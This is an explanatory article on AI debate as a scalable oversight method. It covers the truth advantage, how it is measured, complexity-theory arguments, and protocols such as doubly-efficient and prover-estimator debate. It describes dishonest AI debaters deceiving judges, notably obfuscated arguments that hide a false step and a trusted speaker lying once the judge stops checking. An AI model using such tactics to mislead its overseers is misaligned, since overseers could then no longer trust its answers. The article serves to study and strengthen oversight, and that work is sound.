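# Does Arguing for the True Position Give a Debater an Advantage?

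## What does it mean to say that truth has an advantage in debate?

In AI safety research, debate is a method for checking the work of AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while at OpenAI. The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how people can keep giving AI systems accurate feedback once they can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good. For example, hardly anyone can check a thousand-page proof, but if one system calls the proof sound and an equally able rival points to a single faulty line, a person may be able to judge that line.

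The method works only if truth is easier to defend than falsehood. If a skilled advocate could win just as often with the wrong answer, the verdict would not indicate which answer is right, and training on verdicts would only produce good advocates. The debater who defends the correct answer is the true side, and the opponent is the false side. The truth advantage is the extra chance of winning that a debater gets from being on the true side when both debaters are equally skilled, the speaking order is fair and the judge has no prior leaning.

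The hope that truth will win in open debate is old. John Milton, arguing against the licensing of books in *Areopagitica* (1644), trusted truth to prevail "in a free and open encounter", and John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended open discussion as the way people exchange error for truth. Anyone who intends to train a machine on the outcome of a debate has to specify how able the two parties are, what the audience believes beforehand and how long the debate can run, which Milton and Mill did not have to do.

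### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because only one can win. During training, the system debates copies of itself, and the judge's verdicts serve as its reward. Afterwards, it can answer questions without a debate.

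Irving and colleagues illustrate good play with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali at first and then of Alaska after the passport objection. Two strong players find the one line of argument that decides the question, so beaches, prices and the season never come up. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through loses, having in effect admitted that Bali was a better answer than Alaska.

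In this original form, the debaters choose their answers and may agree. Most experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that researchers can count how often each side wins.

What a debater learns to do in training depends on the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose each debater can open with either the right answer or the wrong one. If both give the same answer, each wins half the time. If they differ, suppose the one with the right answer wins 70% of the time. When both give the wrong answer, either can raise its chances from 50% to 70% by switching to the right one. The other, now at 30%, can get back to 50% by switching too. Once both give the right answer, neither has a reason to switch back, because that would cut its chances to 30%. The only equilibrium is therefore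 for both debaters to give the right answer.

Suppose the rules stay the same, but the judge finds the wrong answer more appealing, so that the true side wins only 40% of the mixed debates. By the same reasoning, the game now settles with both debaters lying.

In the 70% version, giving the right answer is also a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. Dominance is a stronger property than equilibrium, which only requires a strategy to be best against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes more elaborate rules under which honesty is dominant for both players, provided the paper's assumptions hold.

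Irving and colleagues assumed that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they hoped, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium, and ordinary self-play training can get close to one. They supported the idea with a proof about perfect players and an idealised judge, but said that whether the claim holds in any particular real setting is an empirical question.

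### What "harder" can mean

"Harder" is a loose word, and researchers have tested at least three different ideas under it.

One version of the claim is that the true side wins when both debaters argue as well as anyone could. The training argument depends on this version, which requires the true side to have winning replies, however hard they are to find. Nobody can observe perfect play, so experimenters make one debater honest and the other a liar, see whether the honest one wins, then strengthen both and check whether the gap grows. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave each AI debater two chess-style ratings, one for its matches on the true side and one for its matches on the false side. They measured the advantage as the difference between the two ratings. On that scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about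 64% of the time.

Another idea is that a lie takes more effort to sustain than to refute, because it has to fit everything around it. Irving and colleagues devised a game in which two people can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and marks a spot as the cat's green eye. Bob has to maintain that it shows a dog, so he can't admit that the spot is a cat's eye and calls it a blade of grass. Alice then points out that grass would leave green above or below the spot. Bob has to invent another explanation, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. One can measure this advantage in time, words or computing power. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) encountered it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They held back each pair of speeches until both debaters had finished, because the dishonest one often took longer and the delay would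 have revealed who was lying.

In the remaining sense, which involves no opponent, truth has an advantage if the same advocate moves listeners further when the claim is true. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) use "truth advantage" in this sense in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They assign an advocate the right or wrong answer to a question that the listener has already answered. When the advocate and listener disagree, they measure how often the listener switches to the advocate's answer and how many points the listener's confidence shifts.

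Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turned the comparison into a formula that fits debates and lone advocates alike, the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an advocate argue for it, and p(false) is the same probability for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from separate sessions. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the two sessions would be the same, so the probabilities sum to one and the measure depends only on how much the judge believes the true answer.

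One of these advantages can exist without another. A salesman for Bali who keeps quiet about the passport may convince as many customers as an honest salesman for Alaska, so arguing for the truth gives a lone advocate no advantage here. But the Bali salesman loses every sale once a rival points out that the passport can't arrive in time. A forger may spend months on a document that an archivist can disprove in an afternoon, and still win the case because the jury can't follow the archivist. A decisive refutation may also exist but take longer to find than the debate lasts, in which case best play favours the true side but actual play may not.

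An advocate who is uneasy about lying will also do worse with false claims in front of almost any audience. This disadvantage comes from the advocate's unease, which training a system purely to win could remove. So evidence that listeners resist a lone liar only modestly supports the claim about best play.

### What can pass for a truth advantage

The true side may win most of its debates for reasons other than the debating, most obviously because the judges already leaned toward the right answer. Michael and colleagues dealt with this by asking judges for their probabilities before the debate, and by using questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read, so that most opening estimates were close to 50%. Khan and colleagues had judges answer some questions without a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI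 Models Do Not*, arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. A judge's leaning can also hide a real advantage. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, which could lead a judge who leaned the wrong way to dismiss a good refutation.

Speaking order also matters, because the last speaker can make a point that nobody answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, the AI judge favoured the second debater in all but one pairing of models. The usual remedies are to have both debaters write each round's speech simultaneously, or to run the debate twice with the order reversed.

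When debaters differ in skill, a different swap is needed. Suppose Ann and Bo debate the same questions twice, exchanging sides. Ann wins 80% of the time on the true side and 60% on the false side, so she averages 70% and is the better debater. When she argues the false side, Bo argues the true side and wins 40% of the time, so the true side's average across both debaters is 60%. The true side does have an advantage here, but a researcher who only put Ann on that side would have reported a win rate of 80%. Having a model debate a copy of itself removes this problem, at least for general skill.

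It does not remove half-hearted arguing, which may be the most troublesome imitation of a truth advantage when the debaters are AIs. Developers train their models to be honest, and a model told to defend a falsehood may argue feebly or simply give in. Jones and colleagues tagged every conversation in which the advocate abandoned its position, and almost all of the AI concessions came on false claims. They also note that the true answer was always the one their AI advocates would have given if asked neutrally, so an advantage from arguing for the truth would look the same as an advantage from arguing for what the model believes.

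A debater's beliefs can be wrong, though. According to the 2025 paper on debaters' beliefs, lying means defending what one believes to be false, so a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer can defend it without the liar's supposed handicap. To tell whether an advocate is lying or sincerely mistaken, researchers need to record what the advocate believes before assigning a side. Jones and colleagues could do this because their human advocates had answered every question themselves beforehand.

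### Why a win rate needs two comparisons

When a judge chooses between one right and one wrong answer, the true side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. That number means little unless it is compared with the judge's accuracy before the debate and with accuracy under consultancy, where one advocate argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. A consultant defends a randomly assigned answer, and the judge can ask questions. The consultant gets twice a debater's word limit so that judges have as much to read as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this method rewards the model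 for answers that sound right, whether or not they are true.

Imagine three panels of judges. In each, the true side wins 70% of its debates.

| Panel | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Panel A was as accurate before anyone spoke as after the debate. Debate beats consultancy there by ten points only because consultancy made the panel less accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) warn in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. They therefore also had the judge answer alone.

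Panel B gained twenty points from debate, but would have gained the same from consultants, who argue without an opponent. Suppose its judges believed consultants 90% of the time when they were right and 50% of the time when they were wrong. The judges were then correct in 90% of sessions with a right consultant and 50% of sessions with a wrong one, or 70% overall. They can tell a true case from a false one without an opponent's help. Panel C's judges can't, because they believed right and wrong consultants equally often, 80% of the time. That made them correct in 80% of sessions with a right consultant and 20% of sessions with a wrong one, or 50% overall, and they reached 70% only with debate.

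Even the before-and-after comparison can mislead if it uses totals alone. Suppose 70 of Panel A's 100 judges began right and 30 began wrong. If 15 of the 30 switched to the right answer and 15 of the 70 switched to the wrong one, the total would still be 70, although the true side had converted half of its opponents and the false side only about a fifth. Some judges may switch only because they are unsure, which one could estimate by asking the question twice with no debate in between. It's better to count the switches in each direction, or to start with equal numbers on both sides.

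Accuracy is an even worse guide when the AI system picks its own answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the system says. This judge would usually be right, because current models mostly choose the correct answer to questions they can solve, but would believe a lie just as readily.

A win rate and a gain also differ in real data. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it, a gain of about seven points.

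## Why would the true side win if both debaters played perfectly?

The argument comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that makes no mistakes but has to finish quickly. Specifically, it must run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They then asked how hard a question two perfect debaters could settle in front of this judge.

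### From one adviser to two opponents

On its own, the judge can settle only questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, such as the sum of a column of figures. This class of questions is known as P.

Suppose the judge now has a brilliant adviser it doesn't trust. The judge must decide whether the guests at a wedding can be seated at five tables, given a long list of pairs who refuse to sit together. Finding a seating plan may take an enormous search, but if the adviser produces one, the judge only has to check it against the list. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked in this way.

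If no plan exists, the adviser would have to rule out every possible arrangement to prove it, and nobody knows a general way to do that briefly. With an opponent, the judge needs to hear only one reply to settle the claim. If Alice claims that no plan exists, Bob can beat her by producing one, and if a perfect Bob produces none, she is right.

Alice and Bob can go on taking turns. With one turn each, Alice can win if

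there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts (x, y)

where x is her statement and y is Bob's reply. Another pair of turns adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, again polynomially, the debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether Black can force a win from a given position in Go, if the rules limit the number of moves. Two perfect players can answer it by playing the game out in front of a beginner who can count the score.

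This mathematics is much older than AI debate. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) studied an imaginary computer with two kinds of branching step. At an "existential" step it accepts if at least one way of continuing leads to acceptance, and at a "universal" step only if all of them do. *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, describes this as a game in which one player chooses at the existential steps and the other at the universal steps. The machine accepts exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. Chandra and colleagues proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

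Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE because a computer with modest memory can work out who wins any such game, by trying the lines of play one at a time and reusing the same memory. To see why it can solve every problem inside PSPACE, take a computation that uses 100 bits of memory. It can pass through 2^100 states, about 10^30, so nobody could check it from start to finish. But Alice can state what the memory held halfway through, and Bob can say which half contains a mistake. After halving the disputed part a hundred times, they are arguing about a single step.

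Nearly all computer scientists expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were the same, adding a perfect opponent to a perfect adviser would not let the judge answer any more questions.

### A disputed sum

The halving is easier to follow with ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a judge has time to add two numbers and look up one entry in a list, but not to add the whole list: 14, 9, 23, 7, 31, 12, 5, 18. The total is 119, but Alice says it is 129. Whenever Bob disputes a total, Alice must give a subtotal for each half, and Bob picks which half to dispute next.

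| Entries in dispute | True total | Alice's claim | Her two subtotals | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 9, 23, 7, 31, 12, 5, 18 | 119 | 129 | 63 and 66 | 63 |
| 14, 9, 23, 7 | 53 | 63 | 28 and 35 | 35 |
| 23, 7 | 30 | 35 | 28 and 7 | 28 |
| 23 | 23 | 28 | none | the judge looks it up |

Alice loses because two correct subtotals can't add up to a wrong total, so at every stage at least one of her subtotals is false and Bob can point to it. In the second row she spreads the error over both halves, which makes both subtotals false and lets Bob challenge either one. By the end she has to claim that an entry of 23 is 28.

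If Alice had said the total was 119, she could have given 53 and 66 as the subtotals, then kept giving correct subtotals for whichever half Bob disputed until the judge looked up an entry and found that it matched her claim. So the true side can win in either role, and Alice can beat a perfect Bob only if she starts with the right total.

Narrowing eight entries down to one takes three halvings, and narrowing down a million takes twenty. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. Their judge only has to add and subtract during the debate and test one number at the end.

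When Alice is honest, the judge directly confirms only that one entry is what she said, which is almost no evidence about the total. It accepts 119 because Bob would have won if he had found a false subtotal, and he didn't find one.

### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem requires a judge who works in polynomial time, but such a judge might still have to read a very long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the total number of bits in the question and transcript that the judge has to look at.

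Their proof hands most of the judge's work to the debaters. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation by which the judge would have reached a verdict. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step, which has one result and two inputs. If the calculation has m steps, the judge reads about

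log₂(m) + 3

bits. For a billion steps, that is 33.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. When the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. For a million-bit question, that minimum is about 20. They say such a question takes around 20 queries, but if the judge's calculation takes a trillion steps (a million squared), the method above needs 43, which is still far fewer than a million.

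Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, had already imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates, who chooses at random which bits to hear. In a later paper of theirs, *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, the voter reads a fixed number of bits of the debate and flips a number of coins that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. The 2026 judge needs no coin flips, but the two bit counts aren't directly comparable because the earlier one doesn't include bits of the question.

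The 2026 result matters for oversight because human time is scarce, and the earlier theorem put no useful limit on how much of it a debate would need. The debaters do the work instead, since Alice may have to write billions of entries and Bob has to find the bad one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both have unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little human reading.

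### What keeps the debaters honest

A judge who reads only 33 bits has to trust the debaters about the rest. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this trust could remove the debaters' incentive to be honest, which is the judge's reason for trusting them.

Suppose the judge favours whichever answer seems more likely to be true, and training has gone well enough that the first speaker nearly always gives the right answer. The judge comes to expect this, so when the second speaker objects, the objection is probably a lie. Even a proven error by the first speaker may be an accident that doesn't make the answer wrong. The first speaker can now refuse to split its total into subtotals, since the judge already believes it and subtotals would only give the opponent something to attack. Nothing then stops the first speaker from lying. Early in training, by contrast, no one has reason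 to believe either side's subtotals, so a debater gains little by offering them.

In a later post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski added that the PSPACE argument depends on the judge accepting claims about large calculations until someone refutes them. In his view, if the judge instead weighs each claim on its own merits, debate can solve only problems in NP.

Paul Christiano, one of the proposers of debate, replied that if the debaters disagree about a sub-claim, the rest of the debate should be about that sub-claim alone, and whoever wins it should win the whole debate. If nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume that its speaker could have defended it in the time remaining. A debater who supports its answer beats an opponent who neither supports its own answer nor challenges that support. Under these rules, the first speaker can't rely on its reputation. Christiano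 acknowledged that how much a judge may infer from an unchallenged claim was still an open research question.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested assigning the debaters to opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, so that the judge has no idea beforehand which one is right. Demski said this greatly reduced his worry. It also changes the debate's purpose, because debaters who can't choose their answers can't learn to choose the true one, and the judge can only find out whether the false side gets caught.

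The objection applies to people and to AI judges that keep learning, but not to the theorem, whose judge is a fixed program that can't become more trusting. Christiano's rule would make these judges behave more like the program, but it is hard for a person to follow, since they may have to rule against an answer that still looks right when its defender has lost an argument about one detail.

### Does the question split into steps the judge can check?

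The sum is easy to split because the subtotals determine the total and anyone can look up an entry. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, stated the general condition that every correct answer must have a tree of sub-questions in which a person can verify the answers at the bottom and see that each higher answer follows from those below it. Only the debaters have to find the tree.

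Shah also explained that if every statement, true or false, has a convincing reply, whoever speaks last wins, and honest players have no edge over dishonest ones. But if false lines of argument always run out before the debate ends, the honest player gets the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium. Demski agreed with both points.

The judge also has to be right about the last step, since Alice wins if the judge misreads 23 as 28. But the judge may not need to understand the subject to be right. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the object is unique. A judge who doesn't know what these words mean can still see that she is wrong. She can't go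 back and dispute one of the agreed statements, because she began by claiming to have found the first mistake in the proof.

Some questions are hard to split up even though each step is easy to check. Suppose Alice simulates the weather with a model that involves chance at each step. She can choose the chance events so that each one is plausible but the final forecast is absurd, just as no single head is suspicious in a run of a hundred heads. Irving and colleagues noted that fixing the random numbers in advance would restore the theorem, but they doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

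Other questions need a longer debate than the rules allow. For these, the proposal is for the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. If Alice says that a game can't be decided within a hundred moves, Bob can try to win it in that many. If he fails, she has justified her claim.

### When nothing the debaters say can be checked

Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about such cases. In their model, two debaters with opposed answers care only about winning, and the messages they send the judge don't themselves affect anyone's payoff. In one equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, each debater makes the same speech whether its answer is right or wrong,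 so the judge learns nothing and keeps its initial view. Because the judge ignores the speeches, neither debater gains by changing its own. If the judge would have been right 60% of the time without a debate, it is still right 60% of the time.

That is the worst equilibrium, and there may be better ones. Chen and colleagues accept that other researchers have found informative debates and conclude only that competition alone doesn't guarantee that a debate will be informative.

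Their theorem doesn't contradict the PSPACE argument, because the judge in the babbling model lacks facts, while the judge in the PSPACE argument lacks computing power. The first judge already draws every possible conclusion from what it knows, so given the list of eight numbers, it would have known the total before anyone spoke. The second has the list but can't work through it, and debate can make up for that with arguments the judge checks against the list. If the judge lacks the facts themselves, the debaters need to be able to show it evidence that a liar couldn't fake.

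Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which language models looked for errors in another model's answers. They scored performance out of 100, penalising missed errors more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini averaged 81 on its own. When it debated Llama 3.1 70B competitively and also acted as the judge, the average was 62. Babbling would explain a lack of improvement, but not a fall of 19 points. The researchers blame misleading evidence and overconfident claims, which can fool a real judge but not the theorem's ideal judge.

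### The handwritten-digit experiment

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures. Two players saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, while the judge, a small neural network, did not. One player named the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns showing the judge one bright pixel at a time, up to four or six in all. A player could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't falsify its value.

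A search program, not a trained player, picked each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the actual judge, which made the play fairly close to perfect. The liar also got to try all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them worked.

| How often the judge was right | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not tied to one digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
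| Debate, liar commits to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The bottom row contains the headline results, but they aren't directly comparable with the top row, where the judge chose among ten digits. In the bottom row the liar had already committed to a digit, so the judge chose between only two. All ten digits were still possible in the middle row, which gives a fairer estimate of the gain, about 12 points with four pixels and 15 with six. That gain also depended on who moved first. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, the judge was right 51.0% of the time, hardly better than with random pixels.

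The liar won mostly on a few digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The researchers suggest this was probably because the rules let players show only bright pixels. An honest player defending a 5 couldn't show the judge the decisive evidence, which was the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

### Finding the winning moves

In the disputed sum, Bob can point to the false half only if he has added up the numbers himself. To catch a false count of the primes below 2^100, he would have to know the true counts. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls that assumption too strong. Without it, there may be a false step that Bob can't find. Irving and colleagues called the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and didn't expect practical machine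 learning to solve every problem in the class.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, go further and doubt that any AI will solve the worst cases of even NP's hardest problems. They argue that an AI that seems to solve such problems has probably learned regularities in the cases that come up. Debate's success then depends on whether debaters can learn to win with the truth when they see only the judge's verdicts and don't know the judge's standards in advance.

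They give a small example in which this goes wrong. One question has two possible answers and two possible arguments. The first argument proves the right answer whatever the critic replies. With the second, the verdict depends on the critic's reply. The debater proposing answers keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses. The critic aims to lose as little as possible against the strongest conceivable opponent. But that opponent would beat every critic every time, so by this standard all critics are equally good, including one that always concedes. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument, and if it does, a critic that always concedes lets it win forever.

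This problem can be fixed by counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided. The proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training lasts. A critic rewarded for each win might well find the better reply anyway, so the example is more a warning about how to define success than a forecast of what training will do. But Lechner and colleagues also construct a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even when only avoidable losses count. In that case, two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake.

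## Does the advantage survive when the debaters' computing power is limited?

A debater with limited computing power can know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to say where. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a quick way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Only one of her statements is false. Bob can't tell which, and if he guesses, she divides that range into a thousand smaller ones. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020) and reported that people debating physics problems could build them too. Lying this way takes almost no effort, while refuting the lie may take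 more computing than anyone has, which is the reverse of what Irving and colleagues had hoped.

The judge can't throw out every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. In both cases, one debater says a long chain of claims is sound, and the other says there must be a mistake in it somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. Researchers have since proved theorems about both kinds, starting with the small ones.

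### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which Alice must write down every step of the reasoning behind her answer, so that Bob can read it all and point to one bad step for the judge to check.

Alice can no longer defend her false claim that the number is prime. To rule out every factor, she would have to write down a division for each candidate, and there are far more candidates than atoms in the observable universe. Any shorter argument must contain a false step, which Bob will find as he reads.

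The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. For questions of this kind, the honest debater again has an advantage. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater can win with only slightly more, on the order of T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. When a model drafts a legal contract, for example, a human rater would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand.

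Human judgement is rarely a clear yes or no, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to cover uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out studies with clear flaws, and for each one she must state how likely a human rater would be to call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if about 75% of them call it flawed.

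If nobody objects, the review still has to treat the study as either flawed or sound. If Alice made that choice, she could steer the result, as she could in the weather simulation. Instead, a fresh copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and use it to choose between flawed and sound with the probability Alice stated. The fractional part is random as long as at least one debater picks randomly, so a liar can't control it.

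Small errors in these probabilities can still add up over a long review. The theorem therefore uses a number, K, to measure how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If no human judgement shifts by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability shifts by less than K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², and the method saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T. Even when K is 1, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million human opinions with the constants in the published protocol. Proofs like this are seldom written to keep the constants small, so a practical version could probably work with far fewer opinions, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

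The guarantee covers every question whose full argument a patient person could check from beginning to end. Alice may propose the plan for answering the question, as long as she also writes out why the plan is right. But Bob has to read everything, so the protocol reduces only the human's work. Both debaters also have to predict very accurately what a human would say about each step. Some true answers have no argument that a human could check and that is short enough to write down, and the protocol can't help the true side in those cases.

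### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) goes back to splitting claims into parts, which was supposed to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim. A human judges the claim they reach at the end. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she got the direction right and loses points if she didn't, and Bob's score is the reverse of hers.

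In the debate about the prime, Bob can say that exactly one of the thousand ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. That fits his belief that the number isn't prime. For 999 of the ranges, his estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, and Alice can't find the remaining one any better than he can, so she gains almost nothing. A code reviewer does something similar when he can't name a bug but asks for more tests before approving the program.

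Bob can't win by doubting everything, because his estimates must be consistent from round to round. If he calls a true claim unlikely, he must also call some of its parts unlikely, then some of their parts, until he contradicts himself or reaches a claim that the human can check. The points at stake grow at every level, so an honest Alice then wins more than she lost earlier.

The guarantee limits a dishonest Alice's average score across questions. Suppose an honest Alice would score one point per question. If she instead answers 20% of questions wrongly, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that a Bob with computing power comparable to hers can hold her average to about 0.8, even if she obfuscates. At the theorem's Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly.

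To be sure of her point, an honest Alice needs a correct argument that is stable, and she must be able to answer all of its sub-claims. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε. The 2025 preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem incorrect, and a July 2026 revision fixed the mistake.

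To see why stability matters, suppose the number really is prime and Alice argues for it with the same thousand ranges. Bob can give the same estimates as before. He is badly wrong about the conclusion but off by only a tenth of a point on each range, so Alice again has little to gain by going into any of them. The protocol rejects both her true argument and the false one because it can't distinguish them. Instability therefore makes the protocol miss some right answers but doesn't make it accept wrong ones. Alice can still win if she finds a single stable argument for the same conclusion.

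Another limit is that the theorem's bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For ten sub-claims this factor is already about a billion, so in general Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof also builds Bob by a procedure that would need to know the right answers, so it shows that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but not that training would find one.

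In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tried to train language models on the debate protocol, using reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks whose answers they could verify. They report that the incentives were misaligned, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Checking one paper at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, handles the same class of questions with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the conclusion depends too delicately on them, Bob points this out and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities he works out from the argument's structure, and Alice has to split and defend it next. After a set number of levels, a human judges the remaining sub-claim.

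The paper's example is a research claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them really do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Those papers are among the two thirds that she counted as support. If Bob draws one of these at random, he catches her with probability

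(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the claim. If she is lying about just one, the true count is 49, which is a minority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the lie.

| Papers Alice counts as support, out of 99 | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
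| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers. He doesn't need to have read them or to know which ones Alice has lied about. This is much easier than in the PSPACE argument, where he had to identify the false sub-claim himself.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Majority votes are easy to analyze because every paper counts equally. For other ways of combining sub-claims, the analysis uses fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which measures how thinly a liar can spread lies across the sub-claims.

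A liar has to get the conclusion wrong every time, but can choose at random which sub-claims to lie about. Bob would learn to check any sub-claim that was false too often, so the liar tries to keep the highest rate of falsehood among the sub-claims as low as possible. Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is 1 divided by the lowest value the liar can achieve for that highest rate. With 66 papers counted as support, the liar has to falsify at least 17 of them each time, so some paper must be false at least 26% of the time, and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 papers, the liar can falsify a different one each time and keep every rate down to 2%, so ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs all of a hundred sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100.

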